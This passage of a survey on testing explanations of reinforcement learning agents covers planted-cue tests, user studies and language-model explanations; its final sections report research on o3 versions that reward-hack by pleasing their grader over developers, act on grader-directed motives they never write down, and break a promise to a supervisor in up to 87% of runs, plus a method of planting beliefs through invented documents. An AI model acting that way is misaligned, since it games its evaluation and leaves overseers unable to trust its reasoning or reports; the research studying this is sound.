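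### Tests with a known answer

A researcher can also train an agent to depend on a known feature and check whether an explanation method finds it. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, where one lit pixel marked the action a strong agent would most probably take. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random ones. The two groups looked alike when they played, but their saliency maps were clearly different in all three games, because the agents with useful hints relied on the top of the screen.

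This is good evidence that the method can detect a cue of this kind. The cue was in a fixed place, far from everything else that mattered, and blurring a patch over it destroyed the information. A cue spread over the whole screen, or one that mattered only in combination with another object, would be a harder test.

The researcher must also check that the agent learned the cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that learn by reinforcement learning when to use tools such as web search. Superficial cues in the prompt made the agents use unnecessary tools up to 39% more in some tests, but only if an agent had already learned to use the tool reliably. For the other agents, an explanation that left out the cue would be correct, but a researcher who assumed that every agent had learned the cue would mark the explanation as a failure. The researcher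 can test for this by adding or removing the cue and checking whether the agent's action changes.

Finding the cue is only half the test, because a method might also "find" it in agents that don't use it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) measures both for image classifiers, on images that contain the cue:

detection = similarity(explanation of the model that uses the cue, the cue alone)

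false alarm = similarity(explanation of the normal model, explanation of the model that uses the cue)

A method that always highlighted the top of the screen would get a perfect detection score for the hint pixels, but its false-alarm score would be just as high. The paper's main warning is that explanations may not help people find a cue they don't already suspect. Planted cues make the task look easier than it is, because the researcher knows where to look.

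An agent may also use a misleading cue only in some states. *ReCCoVER* (2022) therefore checks an agent's reasons in critical states, where a mistake matters most. In its medical example, a system should recommend urgent care because of a heart attack, not because of arm pain. The test has to include patients with only one of the two, because if every patient has both, the results can't show which one the system used.

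Explanations can also be checked against a known preference instead of a known cue. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses agents trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid fights in the game Crafter. It scores written explanations by how well a language model can predict the agents' actions from them.

### Playing Connect Four with half the colours

Unrealistic inputs can also distort tests that hide features. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) gives an example from an image classifier. A program searched for the smallest set of pixels that would preserve the label "bird" when all the other pixels were random. The pixels it chose formed the outline of a bird's head that wasn't in the original picture. This set would get an excellent score in a removal test but would be useless as an explanation.

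Shanklin and colleagues mention one remedy, called ROAR, which retrains the model with the features removed. But the retrained model may have learned to use other features, so the result no longer describes the original model. Wäldchen and colleagues instead trained an agent from the start to play Connect Four with missing information. In this game, players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four of their own. During training, they hid the colours of up to half the pieces at random. The agent's input always showed which cells were occupied, which is enough to determine the legal moves.

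They then used this agent to compare explanation methods:

1. An explanation method sees the whole board and scores how much each piece's colour contributes to the agent's preferred move.
2. The agent receives the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces, and only the positions of the rest.
3. The agent chooses its move from this reduced board.
4. The opponent does the same with a different explanation method.

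Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. Three methods did best, with about equal results: DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values; guided backpropagation, a modified gradient; and a search for the smallest set of colours that preserves the agent's output. Ordinary gradients did less well, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the board, came last.

Winning shows that the chosen colours contain enough information to play well, but not that they were the agent's reasons for its original move. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this more directly on 500 boards where the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move, treating the three pieces in the line that the move completed as the correct explanation. The search method, which had done so well in the tournament, was worse at finding these pieces than Shapley values estimated by sampling. It often chose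 pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason. Gradients found the winning pieces well but were weaker in the tournament. The correct answer is still partly an assumption, because the agent might have recognised the winning move by some other pattern.

The agent trained with missing information beat a search program in 66% of games, compared with 94% for an agent trained with all the colours visible, so the test gives results for a weaker player. Another agent was trained with up to all of the colours hidden. When more than half were missing, its choices were essentially random on many boards, and Shapley values that included those cases identified fewer of the winning pieces. The method also can't test an explanation of an existing agent that has always seen the whole board.

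### Choosing tests by level of access

Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers (23%) compare their explanations with those of another method for explaining agents. The random maps in Frostbite and Space Invaders show that even a good score is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

The checklist orders the tests by how much access they need, starting with the least. An explainer that can run one test can usually run the earlier ones too, although access to the agent doesn't always come with access to the environment, or vice versa.

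| What is available | Test to run | What failure indicates | What remains open after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of behaviour | Write down the claim and a result that would refute it, then look for that result in the records | The claim is wrong even for ordinary behaviour | Which of two features that always occur together the agent uses |
| Queries to the agent | Hide the marked features in at least two ways, and compare the result with a random explanation | The agent doesn't depend on those features as claimed, or the replacement misled it | Whether the altered inputs could occur |
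| The agent's weights | Randomise the layers, starting with the output | The explanation doesn't depend on what the agent learned | Whether the explanation is right |
| A simulator that only steps forward | Hide the marked features, or replace the marked actions, during new episodes and measure the return | They weren't critical, or the agent recovered later | Why they mattered |
| A simulator and the training algorithm | Train an agent on a planted cue, confirm that it uses the cue, and try to find it; repeat with an agent that doesn't use it | The method misses known causes or raises false alarms | Whether it finds cues nobody planted |
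| A simulator with edits | Move or remove the object in the claim, keep everything else the same, and count the agent's actions | The claim doesn't hold in general | Whether it holds in situations nobody tried |
| Written-out dynamics | Calculate how the claimed cause changes the outcome | The claim about consequences is false in the model | Whether the model matches the real environment |

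## Testing whether an explanation helps people

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose a car brakes because of a shadow on the road. A saliency map that highlights the shadow is faithful, but a developer who mistakes the highlighted patch for a pedestrian learns something false from it. A passenger may be satisfied with the false explanation that the car detected a pedestrian.

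Researchers can only find out what people take from an explanation by testing it on people, and most don't. Saulières counted 55 user studies in 238 papers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar count by Milani and colleagues, who found 16 in 74 papers.

Even a user study may not measure whether people understood an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the common practice of asking people to rate an explanation, for example by how much they like it or how well they feel they understand it. These ratings record opinions, so to measure understanding, researchers have to give people a task, such as predicting the agent's next action, choosing the better of two agents, finding a fault or working alongside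 the agent.

An explanation can improve people's performance without raising their ratings, or the reverse. In the StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues, causal explanations helped people predict the agent but did not significantly raise their trust in it. In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson asked 232 people about agents that play Ms. Pacman. Some saw video summaries made with a version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, some saw explanations built from data about the agents' play, and some saw both. They predicted the agents' moves, identified risks and important regions, and judged how capable the agents were. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but people's reported trust did not directly correlate with their performance.

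Trust is also an odd thing to maximise. A good explanation of a dangerous agent ought to lower it.

### What to ask people to do

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their measures with a small grid called mini-world. Villagers farm, soldiers protect them, and skeletons try to kill everyone else. Trees, rocks and water block the way. The agent to be explained controls one soldier.

| Measure | Task for the participant | Correct answer in the example | Weakness |
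|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Pick the soldier's next move | North, to protect a villager | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term aims |
| Goal | Choose between protecting the villager, only killing skeletons and dying as soon as possible | Protecting the villager | Somebody has to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Choose what the soldier will do over the next few moves | Cross the nearest bridge | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
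| Changed action | Pick the change to the grid that would make the soldier act differently | Moving the villager three tiles closer | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Teamwork | Play the villager, with the soldier as a partner | None; the team's score and its conflicts are measured | A team can score well without any explanation, and conflicts are hard to measure |

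Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take, although this is a very noisy measure. They use Mini-world only to illustrate the tasks and report no user study in it.

An explanation can make a test invalid by containing the answer. Someone told that "the soldier is going north to protect the villager" could correctly predict the next action without understanding anything else. Counterfactual explanations can likewise give away the answer to the question about changed actions. One solution is to explain the agent's behavior in some states and ask people about others.

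Guessing can also produce high scores. A person who always answered "nothing" for the Flappy Bird agent would be correct about 91% of the time. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action.

Choosing the better agent is a realistic task for anyone who has to decide which version to use. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which people give an agent feedback and then compare its policies from before and after the feedback. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, RACCER's explanations helped people predict actions but not choose between agents.

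### Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people with no training in AI. In the game they built, the agent controls a tank and must attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. It earns points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its allies take damage.

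One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars for six kinds of expected reward, and a fourth saw both. At each decision point, people predicted which target the agent would choose before seeing its choice and the explanation, so a correct prediction had to come from what they had learned earlier.

At the end, everyone described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25% for each of four ideas, with small bonuses and deductions for finer points: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), and the published statistics imply a gap of about 23 percentage points. There was a significant difference between everyone who had seen reward bars and everyone who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same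 comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Part of the advantage may come from the wording of the explanations. The tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and a quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who said so, 36 had seen the bars. Those 36 may have understood the agent better or repeated what the tutorial had told them.

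Predictions are harder to get right by repeating a phrase, and here the results were mixed:

| Decision points | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the people without explanations were right |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst, and people with neither did best |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than guessing |
| 3, 4 and 7 | The two groups with reward bars did best, but at points 4 and 7 they still did no better than guessing |

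At each point, one of the four groups has to do best, so a few wins for each group are weak evidence. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the reward bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

The amount of information was part of the problem. With four possible targets and six kinds of reward, the full display had 24 bars, each with five saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues chose not to simplify the explanations so that they would stay true to the agent. At point 6, one person who saw both reward bars and saliency maps tried to combine the tank's health, the friend-or-enemy map and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. Someone with no explanation correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. People who saw reward bars also reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps. However, the group with both explanations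 saw four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group saw one, so the study can't separate the effect of combining explanations from the effect of showing more maps.

The agent also had a real fault. It predicted penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had learned its values while still making random moves, some of which hit allies. The values didn't adjust after the random moves stopped. Only eight people noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars. The bars were the only part of the display that showed these predictions directly, which helps explain why the other groups missed the fault, but about seven in eight of the people who had the bars missed it too.

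Other studies also favour reward bars over saliency maps. Huber, Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps to summaries of an agent's behaviour, but the maps did little to improve people's understanding. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) added reward bars to such summaries instead and found that they helped substantially. The paper suggests that the bars did better partly because they show the values the agent acts on, whereas a saliency map made after training may not accurately reflect how the agent makes decisions.

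### Confident and wrong

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to do. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred people then saw four explanations of each of four kinds and chose the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

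| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given as "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among those | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

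People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often after reading the description. When they were "very confident" after reading it, only 21% of their answers were correct. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have concluded that the two explanations worked about equally well.

People shown the expected rewards did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and they identified its goal 50.5% of the time. The average for the other three goals was about 30%. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that such maps work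 only if the features people consider important for a goal are the ones the network uses.

The study provides good evidence that people can be confident in explanations from which they learn almost nothing. It doesn't establish that the explanations raised their confidence, because every group received one. The closest substitute for a group without an explanation is the description of the next action, which Gyevnar and Towers propose as a possible baseline. Saliency maps lowered both confidence and accuracy compared with that description. The most successful explanation was a video of the agent playing, so people might have done just as well by watching ordinary clips.

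The confidence scale is also rather vague. "Confident" might mean 60% sure to one person and 90% to another, so it is impossible to say exactly how overconfident people were. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the survey should have included attention checks throughout.

### Teaching people a robot's policy

People may also learn more from an explanation if they have to work with it. In school mathematics, pupils who find and correct mistakes in worked solutions tend to remember the method better. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried this with two simulated robots. One delivers a package and has to decide when a detour around mud is worthwhile. The other can fetch a skateboard that reduces the penalty for each move. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so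 that people couldn't rely on common sense.

All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and then practised on new grids in one of three ways:

- The first group predicted the robot's path.
- The second group also explained their reasoning.
- The third group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and corrected it.

Everyone then predicted paths in unfamiliar grids, immediately and again 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted the exactly correct paths and distinguished near misses from wild guesses by measuring *regret*, the difference in total reward between the robot's path and the participant's.

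The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Narayan nevertheless concludes that explaining one's reasoning and correcting wrong examples improve retention, because the groups that used these techniques got slightly better between the tests while the first group got slightly worse. These differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct paths and p = 0.23 for regret). Only 30 people returned for the second test, including eight from the group that explained their reasoning. These techniques may still work, but this study provides very little evidence that they do.

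### Working with an agent that explains itself

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people cook with an agent in Overcooked. The agent had a higher-level policy that selected subtasks and lower-level policies that carried them out. The explanations reported only the selected subtask, as in "I want to put onion in pot". Fourteen people got no explanations, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them.

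People scored 125 on average without explanations and 114 with them. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136), but the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points worse with explanations to 4 points better. The explanations are therefore unlikely to help players like these much, most of whom had a lot of experience with games, and may have lowered their scores.

Scores rose by 11.2 points per session with spoken explanations, 8.0 with written ones and 5.4 with none, but these differences weren't significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. However, the groups with explanations did not end up ahead, so they may have improved faster only because they started further behind.

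The messages came directly from the agent's choice of subtask, so they were more faithful than most explanations. But the agent sometimes switched subtasks halfway through, and then its last message could mislead a partner who had planned around the onion. Several people in the text group also said they hadn't noticed the explanations until later sessions.

### A design for a sound study

Suppose a developer wants to know whether saliency maps help people understand a driving agent. The developer trains several agents, some of them sound and others with a planted fault, such as braking for shadows instead of pedestrians. Editing the simulator confirms that each faulty agent really has its fault. The participants should be the kind of people who will use the explanations, and the developer assigns them at random to three groups:

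1. The first group only watches clips of the agents.
2. The second watches the same clips with the real saliency maps.
3. The third watches them with wrong maps, which look the same but highlight parts of the road that the agent ignores.

All three groups spend the same amount of time on the clips. The developer then takes the maps away, and everyone predicts what each agent will do in new situations, says whether it has a fault and, if so, describes it. They also give the probability that each answer is right.

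| Part of the design | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A group that only watches | People would have done as well by watching the agent, or by guessing |
| Agents with planted faults | People did well by assuming that the agent behaves sensibly |
| Sound agents among the faulty ones | People found the faults by calling every agent faulty |
| New situations, without explanations | People remembered the clips, or read the answer off the explanation |
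| Deliberately wrong explanations | Any map would have helped, perhaps by making people look more closely |

Planting faults in agents is a practical way to test whether explanations help people, as well as to test the explanation methods themselves. According to Anderson and colleagues, Greydanus and colleagues found that saliency maps could help non-experts detect agents that relied on hint pixels. In such comparisons, the group that watches the agent without explanations needs the same feedback as the other groups. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, people who received no explanations still saw the correct answer after each prediction.

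The group with wrong maps is the least common part of the design, but it can change the conclusion completely. Imagine three possible sets of results for predicting the agent's actions:

| Only watching | Real maps | Wrong maps | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 60% | The content of the real maps helped |
| 60% | 75% | 74% | The maps helped, but what they highlighted made no difference |
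| 60% | 61% | 45% | People believed the maps, but the real ones added almost nothing to the clips |

Without the third group, the first two cases would look the same.

Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking participants how likely their answers are to be right. Participants who are 80% sure on average but right 60% of the time are overconfident by 20 percentage points. If real and wrong saliency maps raise confidence equally but only the real ones raise accuracy, people can't tell good explanations from bad ones, and their satisfaction with an explanation doesn't indicate its quality.

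The study also has to be large enough. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, an 80% chance of a significant result requires roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. The difference that Fernandes and Sardinha observed was about half a standard deviation. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group, or 189 for all three.

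## Explanations written in words by language models

A layperson can read a sentence more easily than a saliency map or a bar chart of rewards, and a language model can write one about almost any agent. Sometimes the language model describes another agent, such as a driving policy, from a record of that agent's actions. Other times the agent is itself a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, and people treat that reasoning as the explanation. In both cases, the text can be fluent but have little to do with what produced the action.

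### From a record of play to a paragraph

To have a language model describe another agent, someone first writes a program that turns states and actions into words or labelled numbers. These go into a prompt with a description of the game and often the output of other explanation tools. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues did this for agents that play Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. Their prompt contained the state, the agent's action, the rules and aim of the game, advice on avoiding common mistakes, and a score for each feature from integrated gradients. One answer they considered good was that the agent fired its left engine to reduce its tilt to the left and push itself towards the pad.

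Anyone who knows Lunar Lander could write that sentence without knowing anything about this agent. A language model trained on text about the game can give the same reason for any agent that fires its left engine in that state, including one that picks its actions at random. The reason is a good one for firing the engine, but it may not explain why this policy selected that action.

Giving the language model less to do can reduce the risk. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), a language model interprets the user's question, but the answer comes from a list of the state conditions associated with each action in the data.

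### Explaining or remembering

*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use the record at all. The researchers collected 47 failures in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, and 44 in Lunar Lander, and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one. The models received the last two states and the action between them for Frozen Lake, and the last 50 steps for Lunar Lander. GPT-5 scored the explanations on six measures, including correctness, which it judged by comparing them with a person's explanation.

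The researchers then disguised Lunar Lander by removing its name and reversing the way the prompt presented the state. Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 but rose for DeepSeek-R1. The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored about as well as before or better on the other five measures, such as helpfulness and coherence, so a reader judging them by how well they read would not have noticed the drop in correctness.

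Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drew on memorised knowledge of the game. The differences were modest, though, and the researchers warn that the disguise may not have hidden the game completely. The drop could also have occurred because the models no longer had the game's name, which indicates what the agent is supposed to do. It is hard to explain why a landing failed without knowing that the agent was meant to land. GPT-5 also marked its own answers, although one of the researchers checked all the scores by hand.

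A language model can reasonably use its knowledge of the game to explain why an episode ended badly. In one of the study's examples, the craft has tilted by 2.06 radians, about 118 degrees, when it crashes with its main engine still firing. The record and the rules are enough to work out the correct explanation that it tipped over. But this doesn't explain why the policy kept firing the main engine while the craft was partly upside down, and the study did not test whether language models could.

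### Scores that assume a sensible agent

Belouadah and colleagues marked each explanation from 0 to 2 on two measures. *Soundness* is whether it is right about the game and connects the action to the agent's goal. *Fidelity* is whether it mentions the features with the highest attribution scores. They also tried two ways of improving the text. In one, the language model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its explanation, and a search kept the version with the best marks. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on 500 examples per game, written by OpenAI's o1-preview. These are some of the average marks for Lunar Lander:

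| Language model | Prompt only (soundness / fidelity) | With search | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.93 / 1.93 | 2.00 / 2.00 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 / 1.02 | 1.84 / 1.69 | 1.75 / 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.90 / 1.81 |

These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes about the game. But even a perfect fidelity score of 2.00 doesn't mean an explanation is faithful to the policy. The attribution scores were in the prompt, so a language model could get full marks by picking out the largest numbers. If integrated gradients had identified the wrong features, the text would have repeated the error and still scored 2. Nobody tested the explanations by changing a feature to see whether the agent's action changed.

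A different problem with soundness is that it can penalize true explanations. Belouadah and colleagues give "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad" as an example that deserves 0 because it contradicts the agent's goal, but it would be true of an agent that had learned to avoid the pad. An unsound explanation also automatically gets 0 for fidelity, so the correct account of a badly trained agent, the kind that most needs explaining, would fail on both measures.

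Three language models also marked the explanations by majority vote. Their vote matched the human marks in 76% of cases for soundness and 72% for fidelity. A judge that always answered 2 would have matched about as often, because 70–75% of the human marks were 2. A measure that allows for chance agreement gave 0.63 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Summaries of a whole policy

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used a language model to describe an agent's overall behaviour. A program converted every step of 50 episodes into text, which GPT-4 Turbo then summarised. Because the model's answers varied, they had it write ten summaries and chose one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

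The method was tested on seven agents in small grid worlds. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries. Encouragingly, the summary for an agent that acted at random described unstructured behaviour and did not invent a purpose. None of the students accepted the claim in another summary that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

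The students had seen only the agents' behaviour, so their agreement is evidence that the summaries described that behaviour correctly, but not evidence about the agents' reasons. Some readers missed this difference. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to video summaries made with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, though the text made them no better at recognising which agent it described. One participant wrote that the text had revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The language model had worked out this rule from the 50 episodes, without access to the agent's code or network.

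*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes summarising long records in stages and combining several candidate summaries into one. Combining candidates should remove details that appear in only one of them, but it won't remove a mistake that the language model repeats in every candidate because the mistake fits its background knowledge of the game. Admoni warns that the faithfulness of summaries gets harder to judge as they become more abstract and fluent.

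### Testing each claim on the policy

The method in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, called FAX, treats the language model's answer as a draft and tests it on the policy:

1. The language model decides what information it needs and calls on four tools: Shapley values, HIGHLIGHTS, a search for counterfactual states, and an editor that changes the state and returns the policy's new action.
2. It writes a draft.
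3. It splits the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each.
4. If the evidence for a claim is weak, it works out what the policy should do in a changed state and then runs the policy there, with up to three tests per claim.
5. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges those that remain undecided.

Shapley values and HIGHLIGHTS can suggest claims, but only the state editor and the counterfactual search can confirm them, because those two tools show what the policy does. Suppose the claim is that an agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The test removes the iron from the state. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts the claim as refuted, although the agent might have wanted the pickaxe for iron it hadn't found yet.

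The paper introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to measure the results. The benchmark uses the earlier agents that seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid fights in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. General knowledge of the game can't distinguish these three policies, because they differ only in how they were rewarded. Each of the 41 scenarios combines a policy, a state and a question. The questions cover why the agent did something (10 scenarios), what it would do if something were different (11), what would make it act differently (10), and what it plans to do (10).

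A language model then reads each explanation and writes five predictions, each naming a change to the state and the action the agent should then take. The policy runs on the changed states, and the faithfulness score is the share of predictions that are correct.

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools, with no language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
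| Language model that uses the tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX's draft, without tests | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX's draft, rewritten after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The tools barely helped until the language model had to test its claims. Asking it to reflect on the draft didn't help. In a separate comparison that started from the same drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28), so the improvement came from the tests and not from rewriting.

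A score of 0.46 reflects the accuracy of the evaluator's predictions, not the share of the explanation's statements that are true. Suppose an explanation correctly states that the agent makes pickaxes only when it has stone. The evaluator takes the stone away and predicts that the agent will collect wood, but the agent looks for stone instead. The prediction is wrong even though the statement is true. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction by luck. And because the evaluator bases its predictions on the explanation, an explanation that makes a few simple claims faces easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. The score is suitable for comparing methods tested with the same evaluator. With a smaller language model as evaluator, the scores were lower, but FAX still scored highest.

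Some of FAX's lead may come from the similarity between the method and the test, since both edit states and run the policy. An explanation such as "without stone, the agent looks for stone" gives the evaluator a correct prediction to copy. Copied predictions earn less credit in the paper's tests on tabular data, but not in its tests on Crafter. The paper also acknowledges that it lacks a control in which the language model makes the same number of extra queries to the policy without aiming them at particular claims. It also did not test whether the explanations help people.

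In the tabular tests, which used classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, a language model without tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for guessing. It presumably did so by drawing on general knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). Most of the drop came from the reoffending data, and the score for diabetes rose, so the evidence that the model relied on general knowledge is mixed.

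FAX must be able to query the policy and edit its input in a meaningful way. This is easy in Crafter, where the policies receive 104 named features. For an agent that works from camera images, testing a claim about iron would require a realistic image of the same scene without the iron. If no tool can produce such an image, FAX can only label the claim as unverified.

This method doesn't need the environment's dynamics, because each test checks a single action in an edited state. It can therefore test a claim about a long-term plan only through the next action, and it can't test whether sleeping now would have kept the agent alive. The edited states may also never occur in the game.

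Another approach is to train the language model to write better explanations. Yang et al. (2026), in *Translate Policy to Language*, did this with a learned reward. They found that people and language models could predict agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those written by models trained with earlier methods.

### When the agent writes its own reasoning

Reasoning that an agent writes before acting has an advantage over a description by another model, because the agent can use it to choose the action. But the network may already have selected an action before it starts to write, or the written reasoning may have little effect on the choice.

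Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of these points. They used Qwen3-8B, a language model that can run with or without written reasoning.

When they cut the reasoning off halfway, the decision changed in 27.7% of cases. This looks like good evidence that the decision depends on the missing half. But when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% of decisions changed. Without any reasoning, the model speaks almost every time, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent. Disrupting the reasoning in any way pushes it towards speaking, so many of the changes may have nothing to do with the missing argument. A better measure of the effect of the content is the difference between the two results:

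40.3% − 27.7% = 12.6 percentage points

Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did. The content matters, but much less than the format.

Mendi and Bent then trained the model by reinforcement and tried to make its reasoning more faithful with the reward

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where dep is 1 if finishing the reasoning changes the decision compared with cutting it short, and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 or 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. The bonus brought no measurable improvement. Mendi and Bent suggest that an agent can earn it by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever the reasoning contains.

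They trained three agents with the bonus and three without. The differences between filler and half the reasoning were 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 without it. The averages are 8.4 and 2.9, but the agents without the bonus differ by up to 18 points, so three runs are too few to show an effect. A researcher who had trained one agent of each kind could have found a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. None of the six agents exceeded the original model's 12.6 points.

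Asking a model to reason can also change its policy. A version trained to decide directly scored 0.620 on a measure that weights speaking and staying silent equally, compared with 0.536 for the original model with reasoning. When the directly trained version had to reason first, its score fell to 0.367. Its written reasoning would therefore accompany different and worse decisions than the ones to be explained.

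Agents can also act on motives they never write down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training try to please their *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. In tests designed to bring this out, 30–32% of transcripts contained reasoning about the grader, but 39–42% ended in an action aimed at it. At least 7% of transcripts therefore ended in such an action without any written reasoning about the grader. As of late 2026, written reasoning that mentions an unwanted motive is a useful warning, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the agent has no such motive.

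### Changing what the agent believes about its reward

Whenever a grader rewards what the developers want, an agent that tries to please the grader acts the same as one that tries to do what the developers want, so researchers can't tell from recordings which kind of agent they have. Højmark and colleagues tell the two apart by making the agent believe that the grader and the developers want different things.

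Two copies of the agent are fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learns the reverse. Stating these preferences in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise the prompt as a test. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how an AI system behaved, so that the agent can't imitate an example.

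The documents have to cover both parties, because when they covered only one in early trials, the agents assumed that the other agreed. For example, an agent trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that EU law supposedly favoured, because it concluded that the leadership must support EU law.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

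R is how often the agent shows behaviour f. In the first term, the grader (G) rewards f and the developers (D) want the opposite. In the second term, the developers want f and the grader rewards the opposite. A positive gap means the agent follows the grader's preference over the developers'.

In one test, the agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

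| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

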